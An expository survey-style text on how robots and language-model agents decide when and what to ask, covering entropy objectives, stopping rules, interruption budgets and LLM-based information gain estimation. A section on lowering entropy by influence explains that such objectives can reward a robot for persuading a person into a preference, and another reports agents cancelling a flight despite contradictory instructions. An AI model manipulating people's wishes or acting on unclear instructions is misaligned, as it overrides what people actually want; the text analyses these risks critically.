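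Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, reward reductions in entropy and simplify their objective to the entropy at the end of the planning horizon. Barenboim and Indelman penalize entropy at every step, as do Yotam and Indelman (2023), in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*. Penalizing every step makes sense if uncertainty does harm while it lasts, as it might for a car driving beside someone unpredictable. If the robot only has to be right when it hands over the mug, the final entropy is the better target. A designer who penalizes every step must also adjust the weight to the step length, because halving the step length doubles the total penalty for the same period of uncertainty.

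With discounting, rewarding reductions also favors the early question slightly. If the second step counts for 0.9 as much as the first, the first path scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the second scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Wei shows that the expected information gain of an action is concave in the belief, but the tangent method needs a convex function. If the entropy reductions over all the steps add up to the initial entropy minus the final entropy, a planner can avoid this problem by penalizing only the final entropy.

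### Speaking, looking and moving

The single entropy cost already used to rank asking against driving to the person's desk can also be used in a POMDP to rank plans of several steps that mix speaking, looking and moving. Planning several steps ahead matters because driving somewhere may reveal nothing in itself but determines what the robot can see next.

Suppose the robot with four mugs again adds a penalty of 20 seconds per bit, now for the entropy left at the end of its plan. A question again counts as 25 seconds because the person is on the telephone. The robot could drive to the doorway in 10 seconds and then look at the person's desk for 2 seconds, which would leave 0.2 bits.

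| Plan | Time and interruption (seconds) | Charge for entropy (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Ask one question | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Drive to the doorway | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| Drive to the doorway and look | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Ask two questions | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A planner that considers only one action at a time compares just the first three rows and does nothing, while one that considers two actions at a time drives to the doorway and looks.

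Cooper and Velasquez tested this kind of choice on RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a rover decides which rocks to collect. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but the reading is more reliable close up. It earns 10 points for each good rock, loses 10 for each bad one, and loses half a point for every move or check. With eight rocks on a 7-by-7 grid, a planner with a short horizon scored 11.75 using task rewards alone and 19.57 with a reward for information gain added. With the added reward, it collected 2.15 good rocks per run instead of 0.45, while the number of bad ones stayed at 0.05.

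### A car that probes other drivers

Sadigh and colleagues used an autonomous car's movements to find out whether a nearby driver was attentive or distracted. Both kinds of driver behave much the same on an open road, but if the car edges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not. The driver's response therefore serves the same purpose as an answer to a question.

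The car needs an observation model for these reactions. Sadigh and colleagues learned a driver's reward function from demonstrations in a simulator, then made a distracted version by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions. For each kind of driver, the car predicts the best response to its own planned movements, as if the driver knew the plan in advance. Responses with lower reward are exponentially less likely. At every step, the car searches for the sequence of movements that maximizes the expected drop in entropy plus λ times its ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions.

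The study compared this car with a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove with both cars, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. There were three scenarios:

- The car nudged into the person's lane on a highway.
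- The car braked in front of the person.
- The car inched into an intersection.

The active car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than the other car did, for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001). The average probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, but these averages combine both cars, so they do not measure the benefit of probing. The analysis appears to count many moments from the same drives, so the p-value is weak evidence that the result holds beyond these eight people.

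The car adjusted its probing as it learned. When the driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and backed up. These manoeuvres came from combining the entropy term with the driving reward; nobody programmed them individually. The experiment measured the accuracy of the belief, but not whether the car drove better overall. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept a car that brakes in front of them to see how they react.

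There is separate evidence that knowing about other drivers can improve driving. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated lane changes on a freeway and found that a planner that knew each driver's internal state performed significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were the same. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found in simulation that information from probing improved driving compared with passive learning.

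### Lowering entropy by influence

A robot that can change θ, and not just discover it, has another way to lower entropy. Suppose a person is equally likely to want mug A or mug B, and the robot can persuade them to want A whatever they wanted before. Persuading them lowers the entropy of the robot's belief from one bit to zero, as a truthful answer would, but the robot learns nothing about their original preference.

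The two stages of the belief update separate these effects. If H(predicted) is the entropy after the prediction and before the observation, the expected drop in entropy is

[H(b) − H(predicted)] + [H(predicted) − average H(new belief)]

The first bracket is the entropy that disappears because the state changes. The second is what the robot learns from the observation, and it is never negative on average. Whether an objective rewards influence depends on which brackets it includes, and on whose wishes count:

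| Objective | Ask | Persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy charged after the step (bits) | 0 | 0 |
| Second bracket only (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in entropy about the original preference (bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of the right mug, judged by the final preference | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of the right mug, judged by the original preference | 1 | 0.5 |

Asking and persuading score equally under the first two objectives. In the noisy kitchen, persuading scores higher because a question removes only 0.19 bits. Araya-López and colleagues' formulation permits this, since its belief update includes the effects of the robot's actions and its reward depends only on the resulting belief. Satsangi and colleagues describe the agent as having no preference among states "so long as it knows what that state is", and their equivalence also holds when actions change the state. A robot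 rewarded for accurate predictions can earn that reward by making the person predictable. Ordinary task rewards do not rule out influence either if they measure success by what the person wants at the end.

Experiments confirm that the choice of objective affects how an agent behaves. *Information is Power* (2021) trained agents without task reward in simulated environments, including one with two rooms and moving particles. Minimising the entropy of its belief gives an agent a reason to bring moving objects under control, because stationary objects are easier to track. An agent rewarded for information gain found the particles and watched them but did not stop them. The paper treats control as the goal, which is reasonable for particles but not for a person's preferences.

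Sadigh and colleagues use the drop in entropy, but they assume that a driver's style stays fixed. The first bracket is then always zero, so their car cannot plan to gain by influencing the driver. They acknowledge that the assumption may be false, since a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes. The car could then change the driver without modelling the change, and might mistake the new behaviour for the driver's original style. Curtis and colleagues make a similar but much safer assumption about the hidden properties of their cabinets.

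A car can influence what drivers do. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), a later paper from Sadigh's group, describes a car that can get a person to change lanes or go first through an intersection, and one that probes for information. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, extends the concern to vehicles that talk to their drivers, arguing that such a vehicle helps shape the behaviour it observes.

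Counting only the second bracket removes the reward for persuasion, but creates another problem when θ can change. The robot can never gain more information about a fixed θ than it lacked at the start, but there is no such limit for a changing one. A robot could unsettle the person's preference, ask about it, and collect up to a bit each time it repeats the process. Defining θ as the preference the person had when they made the request avoids both problems, because nothing the robot does later can change it. The robot then needs a model of how its actions affect what people say, which is much harder to supply than a list of mugs. Without that model, it could mistake agreement with its suggestion for evidence of what the person wanted.

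### Expected free energy

*Active inference*, a framework that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, reaches a similar objective from another direction. An active inference agent chooses actions that minimise its *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = −average of ln P̃(o) − expected information gain

P̃(o) is the probability that the designer assigns to each observation, with higher values for observations the agent should prefer. An agent that minimises the whole expression seeks both preferred observations and information. The information gain here is the second bracket above, so influence alone does not increase it.

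The designer sets the balance between task and information by choosing P̃. Wei shows that if P̃(o) is proportional to exp(λ × reward), the agent maximises reward plus 1/λ times information gain, so λ is as free a choice as w in a belief-dependent reward. Supporters often present the combination as a principled way to balance the two terms because both are measured in nats, but the shared unit does not determine λ.

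Wei also examines how well such an agent performs on ordinary task rewards. In its original form, the agent plans as if it would not update its belief later, so it overlooks the usual reason for gathering information. The information term partly compensates for this. Wei proves an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with an optimal planner. This bound is lower than the corresponding one for an agent without the information term, but that does not guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats (2.9 bits) of information, so it does not cover a robot that asks yes-or-no questions, whose answers yield at most one bit each.

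A newer version of active inference plans for future updates to the agent's beliefs. Wei notes that the reward term alone then leads the agent to gather the optimal amount of information, so an extra term for gathering information can distract the agent from its task.

Cooper and Velasquez study the newer version and prove that, without discounting, minimising expected free energy gives the same plan as maximising task reward plus information gain with a weight of exactly 1. The proof covers problems in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged. They describe the weight as derived rather than tuned, but their agent uses task rewards directly instead of log-probabilities of preferred observations, so the scale of the rewards is still a choice. For example, a robot would spend one second to gain a nat of information if its rewards measured time in seconds, but one minute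 if they measured it in minutes.

In Cooper and Velasquez's experiments, an entropy weight of 1 often worked well. On a diagnosis task, it raised accuracy from 89.2 to 97.1 percent and improved the average reward from −2.37 to −1.50 compared with planning on task rewards alone. On an inspection task with eight components, it raised accuracy from 73.0 to 87.9 percent but lowered the reward from −17.85 to −20.60. The main tasks all deduct between 0.5 and 2 points for a test, so they do not show how a weight of 1 performs on a very different scale. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 two-state problems with random costs, penalties and accuracies. A weight of 1 came close to the best possible reward in 9 percent of them when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32 percent when it planned three.

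The equivalence fails when gathering information changes the hidden state, as in drilling into a part to test it. It would also fail if a question changed what the person wants.

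## When to ask, when to stop, and how too many questions arise

A robot that only maximises expected information gain has no reason to stop asking. By the robot's own model, the gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the answer depends at all on what the person wants. With noisy answers, the belief moves towards certainty without ever reaching it. Suppose mugs A and B are equally likely and the robot mishears one answer in ten, independently each time. It asks "Is it A?" and keeps hearing "yes":

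| "Yes" answers so far | Probability of A | Entropy (bits) | Gain from asking again (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.015 | 0.0035 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

The expected gains can never add up to more than the one bit the robot lacked at the start, but the number of questions has no limit. A household robot also has plenty of other unknowns to ask about, such as how the person likes the towels folded. The likely result is *over-querying*, which means asking questions whose answers are worth less than the burden they place on the person.

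### Four stopping rules

Designers have four common remedies:

| Rule | The robot may ask while | The designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | it has asked fewer than N questions | N |
| Entropy threshold | the entropy of its belief is above a limit | the limit |
| Information gain minus query cost | some question gains more than it costs | the cost of each question, in bits |
| Cost that falls with time | its uncertainty exceeds a cost that jumps after each question and then declines | the highest and lowest cost, and the length of the decline |

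In the example above, a budget of two questions, a threshold of 0.1 bits and a penalty of 0.1 bits per question all stop the robot after two "yes" answers. The rules differ more in messier cases.

A question budget limits how many questions the person is asked, even if the robot's model is wrong. But the limit is the same for easy and hard requests. Three truthful yes-or-no answers can identify the mug the person means from eight equally likely candidates, but can only narrow 1,024 candidates to 128. A budget also doesn't make the robot stop early, so it may ask three questions when it needs only one answer.

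### Entropy that no answer can remove

An entropy threshold adapts to the request, but it can keep a robot asking when there is nothing to find out. Suppose a person asks for a mug and would be equally happy with B or C. The robot gives each a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is one bit, which is above its threshold of half a bit. It asks "B or C?" and the person says "either". That reply fits both mugs equally well, so the robot's belief does not change and it asks again. No answer will remove the uncertainty, and the robot doesn't need to remove it, because either mug would do.

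The entropy of a belief is therefore different from the amount of entropy a question can remove, which expected information gain measures. If the robot expects to hear "either" whichever mug it is considering, the gain is zero and any positive query cost is enough to stop it from asking.

That only works if the robot's model allows for indifference. A robot that assumes everyone has a preference will treat "either" as uninformative, calculate that asking again would yield a full bit, and repeat the question. The simplest fix is to add "no preference" to the possible values of θ. If the three values start out equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits, and a truthful "either" reduces it to zero.

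A robot can also be unable to reduce its entropy because the person does not know the answer. In the study by Dogan and colleagues, some people gave the wrong location for an object. A robot that asks questions until its uncertainty about the room falls below a threshold could keep asking such people where the object is. Thresholds were also wasteful in the REVOIR experiments when the simulated person could correct answers.

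### The 2019 stopping theorem

Bıyık and colleagues proposed subtracting a query cost in their 2019 paper on easy questions. Each question q has a cost c(q), which might reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot calculates

r* = max over q of [gain(q) − c(q)]

Their theorem states that the robot should stop if and only if r* is negative.

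The proof has to rule out a series of questions whose combined net gain is positive even though each question's net gain is negative now. The total information from k answers is the gain from the first question, plus the expected gain from the second once the robot has the first answer, and so on. If the answers are independent given θ, each later question gains no more on average than it would if the robot asked it now. A question asked now nets at most r*, so k questions net at most k × r*, which is negative. In the two-mug example, with a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, r* is −0.07 bits after two "yes" answers, so five more questions would net at most −0.35 bits.

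The argument depends on several assumptions, including independence. Without that assumption, it fails for the robot across the table that does not know whose left the person means. Neither of the robot's two questions gains anything by itself, so r* is negative at any positive cost, even though asking both would be worthwhile at a cost of 0.1 bits each.

The total cost must also be the sum of the individual questions' costs. Suppose getting the person's attention costs 0.9 bits and each question costs another 0.2. One question worth 1 bit then nets 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1 bits, but two such questions in the same interruption net 2 − 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7 bits.

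A less obvious assumption is that the robot fixes the number of further questions in advance. The theorem can fail for real robots, which can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose a cupboard holds 17 mugs. The robot gives the person's usual mug a probability of 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the rest. Answers are truthful, and each yes-or-no question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The most informative question is "Is it your usual one?", which gains 0.47 bits, so r* is −0.03 and the robot stops. But a "no" would leave 16 equally likely mugs, and the robot could identify the right one with four more questions, each with a net gain of 0.5 bits. A "no" has a probability of 0.1, so asking once and continuing only after a "no" has an expected net gain of −0.03 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.17 bits.

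This happens because information gain is not adaptive submodular, so a surprising answer can make later questions more valuable. The stopping rule is still reasonable when surprises are rare or reveal little more to learn. It works poorly when the robot assigns a fairly high probability to one hypothesis but would have almost no information about which alternative was right if that hypothesis were wrong.

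Bıyık and colleagues tested stopping only on simulated people. In one version, every question had the same cost. In another, questions cost less when the two motions differed mainly in one feature, which might make them easier to interpret. To set the overall level, they simulated 100 people and found the cost at which the robot would stop once its estimate had levelled off, defined as accuracy varying by no more than 0.02 over three successive questions. They then averaged these costs and tested the average on 100 new simulated people. In every task, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. The costs were therefore based on the robot's learning curve and didn't include any measurement of how much people mind being asked.

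### Bits against effort

To subtract the burden of a question from its information gain, both must be in the same unit. The designer therefore has to decide how many bits justify taking five seconds of someone's time. No single number works, because the value of a bit varies widely. With two equally likely mugs, a truthful answer to "Is it A?" gains one bit and raises the chance of fetching the right mug from 50 to 100 percent. With 1,024 equally likely mugs, a truthful answer to a question that splits them in half also gains one bit, but raises the chance only from about 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

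The number of bits also depends on how finely the designer describes the task. If θ includes which of eight directions the handle should point when the robot sets the mug down, and all eight are equally likely, the belief has three extra bits of entropy. A robot that weights every bit equally would ask about the handle as readily as about the mug.

The value of information measures an answer in task reward, but someone still has to decide how much reward to subtract for an interruption. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-model agents on long tasks with missing instructions, divides the burden of an interruption into three parts: the person has to switch attention, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions erode trust. Of these three, only the waiting time is easy to measure.

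### BALI and the cost of asking again

A second question straight after the first is usually more annoying than the same question ten minutes later. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in BALI, a method for a robot that helps a person cook. The person might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and start boiling water. A language model proposes dishes that fit the words and actions so far, and the robot uses scores for these dishes as its belief about what the person wants to make.

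After each question, the cost of interrupting, C, jumps to a maximum and then falls in a straight line to a minimum over a set period. The robot asks when

H(belief) > C × log n

where n is the number of dishes it is considering. Since log n is the highest entropy that n dishes can have, the robot is comparing C with its entropy as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose C falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over ten steps and there are four possible dishes, so the maximum is 2 bits. Immediately after a question, the robot needs more than 1.8 bits of entropy to ask again. Five steps later it needs 1.2 bits, and after ten steps 0.6.

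The robot asks when its current entropy outweighs the cost of interrupting, although the paper's abstract describes the trigger as using expected information gain. The robot uses information gain only afterwards, to choose what to ask, and calculates it as if all answers were equally likely. The trigger is therefore an entropy threshold that changes over time, and it has the same weakness as a fixed one. If a person is indifferent between two options, the entropy stays at its maximum, so the robot would ask again immediately unless C starts at 1 or more. A falling cost spaces questions out but does not limit their number.

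In practice, the robot asked few questions, averaging 1.94 per session over 967 simulated cooking sessions with recipes that averaged 23 steps. Asking questions raised the share of steps at which its best guess about the dish was correct from 57.5 to 75.2 percent, and reduced its unnecessary actions from 4.9 to 4.1 per session. With a larger language model, the figures were 78.9 percent and 3.1. The correct dish was among the robot's top three guesses 98 percent of the time even without questions, so the answers probably mostly helped it choose between close alternatives.

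Ghose and colleagues also report that the robot's last wrong guess came, on average, 6 to 7 percent of the way through a session. This is hard to reconcile with the figures above, because it would make the robot's guesses right far more than 79 percent of the time. They also did not test the trigger against any other way of timing questions. The simulations are therefore good evidence that about two questions helped, but little evidence that the falling cost triggered them at the right moments.

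The method also ran on a real robot arm in three demonstrations with members of the research group who had not worked on the project. In one, a person wanted "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. When the person answered "the bowl", the robot helped make a salad, although the person marked one step, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. Ghose and colleagues left studying how people perceive such interruptions to future work.

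### How people react to a robot's questions

Older studies did ask people. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms. A person put two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether they formed, for instance, a "house". Everyone taught Simon in four modes:

- Simon asked nothing.
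- Simon asked for a particular example after every one the person gave.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or when more than 80 percent of the possible examples had nothing left to teach it.
- Simon asked only when the person said "do you have any questions?".

Simon looked for the example on which its remaining hypotheses disagreed most. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the answers are truthful, that example also has the largest information gain.

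Simon learned significantly better in all three modes with questions. Without them, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. The three modes did not differ significantly from one another, so asking at every turn had no measurable benefit for learning over asking less. Asking at every turn did make Simon seem more in control. People rated that mode 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the person had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), significantly higher than any other mode. One person found it "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded. When people had to choose between the two modes that asked less, two thirds preferred the one that let them invite the questions.

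People were free to ignore Simon's questions, and they answered a larger share of them when it asked at every turn. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to cooperate more when it asked less. The result probably arose because Simon could request a change to only one of the two shapes, so it sometimes had to ask a useless question as a step towards a useful one. Useless questions were more common in the modes where it asked less, and people often noticed and skipped them. When only informative questions are counted, people refused more often when Simon asked at every turn. The comparison is also weakened because each mode was always paired with the same concept, and people's ratings of how easy a mode was partly reflected how natural they found its concept.

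The order of questions may matter as well as their number. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) had 26 people teach NAO, a small humanoid robot. They compared uncertainty sampling with a strategy designed to reduce the person's workload by considering the flow of the questions, and with a hybrid of the two. The hybrid was a good compromise between what the robot learned and the workload people experienced. Racca and colleagues argue that choosing questions purely for the robot's benefit can slow people down or cause them to make mistakes, which makes the training worse. If so, the burden a question places on a person depends on the question before it, and a designer cannot set a value for that burden for each question separately.

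A robot can sometimes ask questions outside the current task without burdening the person. *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions of a mobile robot with 30 people. Each person described one of four objects, for example as "a blue cylinder", and the robot asked about other objects nearby before guessing which one they meant. The task-oriented version asked three questions, all about words in the description. The inquisitive version asked five and could ask about any word it had heard from earlier participants, such as "heavy".

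The inquisitive robot guessed correctly more often in all three rounds. In the last round, both versions could ask only three questions and had to stay on topic, so its advantage came from what it had learned earlier. That knowledge was useful because people's vocabulary overlapped. Of the 70 words used in the last round, 46 had come up before. If the robot had followed a rule to stop asking when answers no longer helped with the current request, it would not have asked the questions that produced this benefit.

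People also rated the inquisitive robot as more fun and were more willing to use one like it to fetch things. In the second round, when it could ask off-topic questions, they were slightly more likely to say that it asked too many. This was not the case in the first round, when it asked as many questions but only about words from their description. With only five people per version in each round, small differences like this may be due to chance. Thomason and colleagues recruited students and staff at their own university, who may have been more patient with an experimental robot than someone who needed an object fetched would be.

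### Interruption budgets

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on limiting the questions that language-model assistants ask. The paper tests eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with an *interruption budget*, a cap on the number of optional questions in a session. Exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, do not count toward it.

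They also measured a user-attention cost. Each question costs one unit, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable, for instance because the customer has already given the answer. A language model assigns the two surcharges. Compared with agents that could ask as much as they liked, and that earned 49.4 points out of 100 on the tasks, the budgets had these effects:

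| Budget | Attention cost saved | Task reward lost (points) | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column is the fairest measure of what is lost by setting a budget, because agents that never ask already earn much of the reward. Sessions without a budget averaged only 2.84 questions, but some had many more, so a cap of three could still reduce the burden of questions by a third.

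Zhang and colleagues calculate the rate of reward per unit of attention at which a budget of three questions and no budget break even. They leave it to the person being asked to decide how much reward a unit of attention is worth. Questions beyond the third earned 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. Someone who would give up more than about two points to avoid using one unit of attention is therefore better off with the budget, and someone who would give up less is better off without it.

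One of their comparison methods resembles information gain minus query cost. The agent estimated how much a question would reveal about the customer's needs and asked it when the estimate exceeded a cost threshold. This did not lower the attention cost, whereas an instruction to ask sparingly lowered it by 16 percent. When three GPT models used the method under the same budget, they asked as many questions as with the budget alone, but earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost. The result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against the rule, since no threshold would work with poor estimates of information gain.

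Checking questions against a record of the customer's earlier replies worked better, reducing attention cost by a further 13 percent at the same budget with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same kind of check lowered reward at equal cost because the agent dropped useful and useless questions alike.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations to test whether the attention cost matched human judgment. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75 percent of the time, excluding ties. Most of this agreement came from avoidable questions. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' choices barely better than chance. However, the annotators were reading transcripts of simulated customers and did not have to answer any questions.

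The right question budget also depends on the model and the task. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points by asking 5.7 questions per session, while GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points by asking 1.6. In a separate research task, the simulated person held up to 20 clues and revealed one per question. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by only 16 percent and lowered performance by 3.1 points.

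### Answers that come too late

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks, but an answer's worth also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this directly. They removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual number of actions. The missing piece could be the goal, such as what to produce, or an input, such as which file to use. The figures below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

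| Task and missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it in the second half helped little or not at all. By then, an agent that has picked the wrong approach has usually wasted its work. According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint is even worse than none, but the code-repair results contradict this, since late answers still helped considerably there. In the tool-use tasks, late answers about inputs did do worse than no answer, but only by about two cases in 28.

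These results complicate the use of a penalty like BALI's, which makes the robot more likely to ask the longer it has been silent. During that silence, the answer may lose value faster than the penalty shrinks. A question about which dish to make, for example, belongs at the start, even if the robot has just asked something else.

### Asking too little

In 300 further sessions, each with something missing from the instructions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came about halfway through on average, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but it is hard to judge from the rate alone whether it asked too much. Some of the missing details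 could have been guessed, but where they could not, asking in half the sessions is too little.

Pu and colleagues offer a better way to tell the difference, because they measured what each question achieved. On their tool-use tasks, asking raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points, but Sonnet needed fewer than half as many questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11 percent, gained nothing, and ended up 12 points behind. The same model can therefore ask efficiently in one setting and too rarely in another.

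They also tried describing the cost of a question in words. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet's instructions contained either no note about the person, a note that the person was waiting to answer questions, or a note that the person was very busy and should be left alone unless a guess would lead to a factual failure:

| Note about the person | Questions asked | Gain in partial progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
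| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 |

From the first row to the second, 62 more questions added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. A plain sentence about the person's time thus had a large effect on this model, and the agent that asked the fewest questions missed some fairly productive ones.

An agent can also ask good questions but too few of them. In the shopping tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, each simulated customer held back an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a size or a price limit. Even agents with no limit on questions obtained only 31 percent of these requirements. A question budget cannot fix this problem, and a score based only on the questions an agent asked will not reveal it.

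*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that the problem is widespread. It tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask about the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. The models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1 percent of those that called for holding back. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The study counts refusals together with questions, so its figures do not show how often a question would have been the better choice. The models were no better at holding back when the stakes were higher: they did so correctly 58.5 percent of the time when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a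 file, and 61.8 percent when it only called for a report.

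## Estimating information gain with language models

Preference-learning robots could start from a fixed set of features and a formula for how people choose. A household robot told to "get the kitchen ready for tonight" has neither. Here θ is what the person means, which may take a sentence to express, and nobody can list all the possibilities. The person's answers are sentences too, and no designer has worked out how likely someone who wants the table laid is to say "yes" to "Is it for a meal?". Systems built on language models get the possible meanings, the questions and the probabilities of the answers from the model. The formula for expected information gain stays the same, but all its inputs are now estimates.

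### One round, step by step

Most of these systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses, which are short descriptions of what the person might mean.
2. The program gives each hypothesis a weight. These weights are its belief.
3. The model proposes questions, usually yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so that the program can list the answers.
4. For each question and each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely a person who meant that would be to give each answer.
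5. The program computes the expected information gain of each question.
6. It asks the question with the largest gain.
7. It reweights the hypotheses using the answer, or discards those that fit badly, and may ask the model for new ones.

The REVOIR assistant by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues works in much the same way but scores the expected result instead of the entropy.

For the kitchen, suppose the model proposes four hypotheses: lay the table for guests, clear the worktops for cooking, clean up for the landlord's inspection, or empty the room for painters. The program weights them equally, so the entropy is 2 bits. The model then proposes three questions and estimates the probability of a "yes" under each hypothesis:

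| Question | Guests | Cooking | Landlord | Painters | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy given the hypothesis (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it for a meal? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Is anyone coming? | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Shall I start before six? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot asks whether it is for a meal, and the person says "yes". Bayes' rule gives new weights of 0.49, 0.46, 0.03 and 0.03, with an entropy of 1.29 bits. If the program instead discards every hypothesis that gave the answer a probability below 0.2, only guests and cooking remain, and with equal weights their entropy is 1 bit.

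### BED-LLM

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to do this when the program has no list of hypotheses to start from. The first problem is that a language model does not define a single joint distribution over meanings and answers. A program can sample a meaning and then have the model estimate the probability of each answer given that meaning, or sample an answer first and then have it estimate the probability of each meaning. In probability theory the two orders give the same joint distribution, but with a language model they generally don't.

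BED-LLM samples the person's meaning first, then finds the probabilities of the possible answers. The program needs only samples of whichever comes first, but it needs probabilities for whatever comes second to compute an entropy. Probabilities are easy to get for "yes" and "no", but for free descriptions of what someone wants they are spread over countless wordings, so their entropy is a poor measure of how uncertain the meaning is.

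The program uses the same estimator that Bıyık and colleagues used for reward weights, but replaces the formula for human choice with the language model's answer probabilities. Where possible, it reads these probabilities directly from the model's output rather than sampling answers and counting them. This version, called a Rao-Blackwellized estimator, is less noisy. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.05, for example, ten sampled answers will all be "no" about 60 percent of the time, and a program that counted them would wrongly conclude that "yes" was impossible.

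The third design choice is how to use past answers. The simplest approach is to put the conversation so far in the prompt and ask the model for hypotheses that fit. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became overconfident too early, and that both problems got worse as the conversation grew. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for varied batches of hypotheses, then checks each one against every earlier question. It rejects a hypothesis if the model, assuming that hypothesis is true, gives any of the person's answers too low a probability. It keeps the remaining hypotheses from the previous turn, removes duplicates and weights the rest equally.

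They tested the method on Twenty Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. The questioner did not see these lists. Averaged over the three categories and six models of the GPT-4o generation, the success rates were:

| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt the model for the next question | 30.3 |
| Prompt it to reason first | 39.5 |
| BED-LLM | 70.7 |
| BED-LLM, choosing the least predictable answer | 57.6 |
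| BED-LLM, sampling the answer before the meaning | 42.2 |
| BED-LLM, with the model judging which question is best | 38.6 |
| BED-LLM, without checking hypotheses against past answers | 26.8 |

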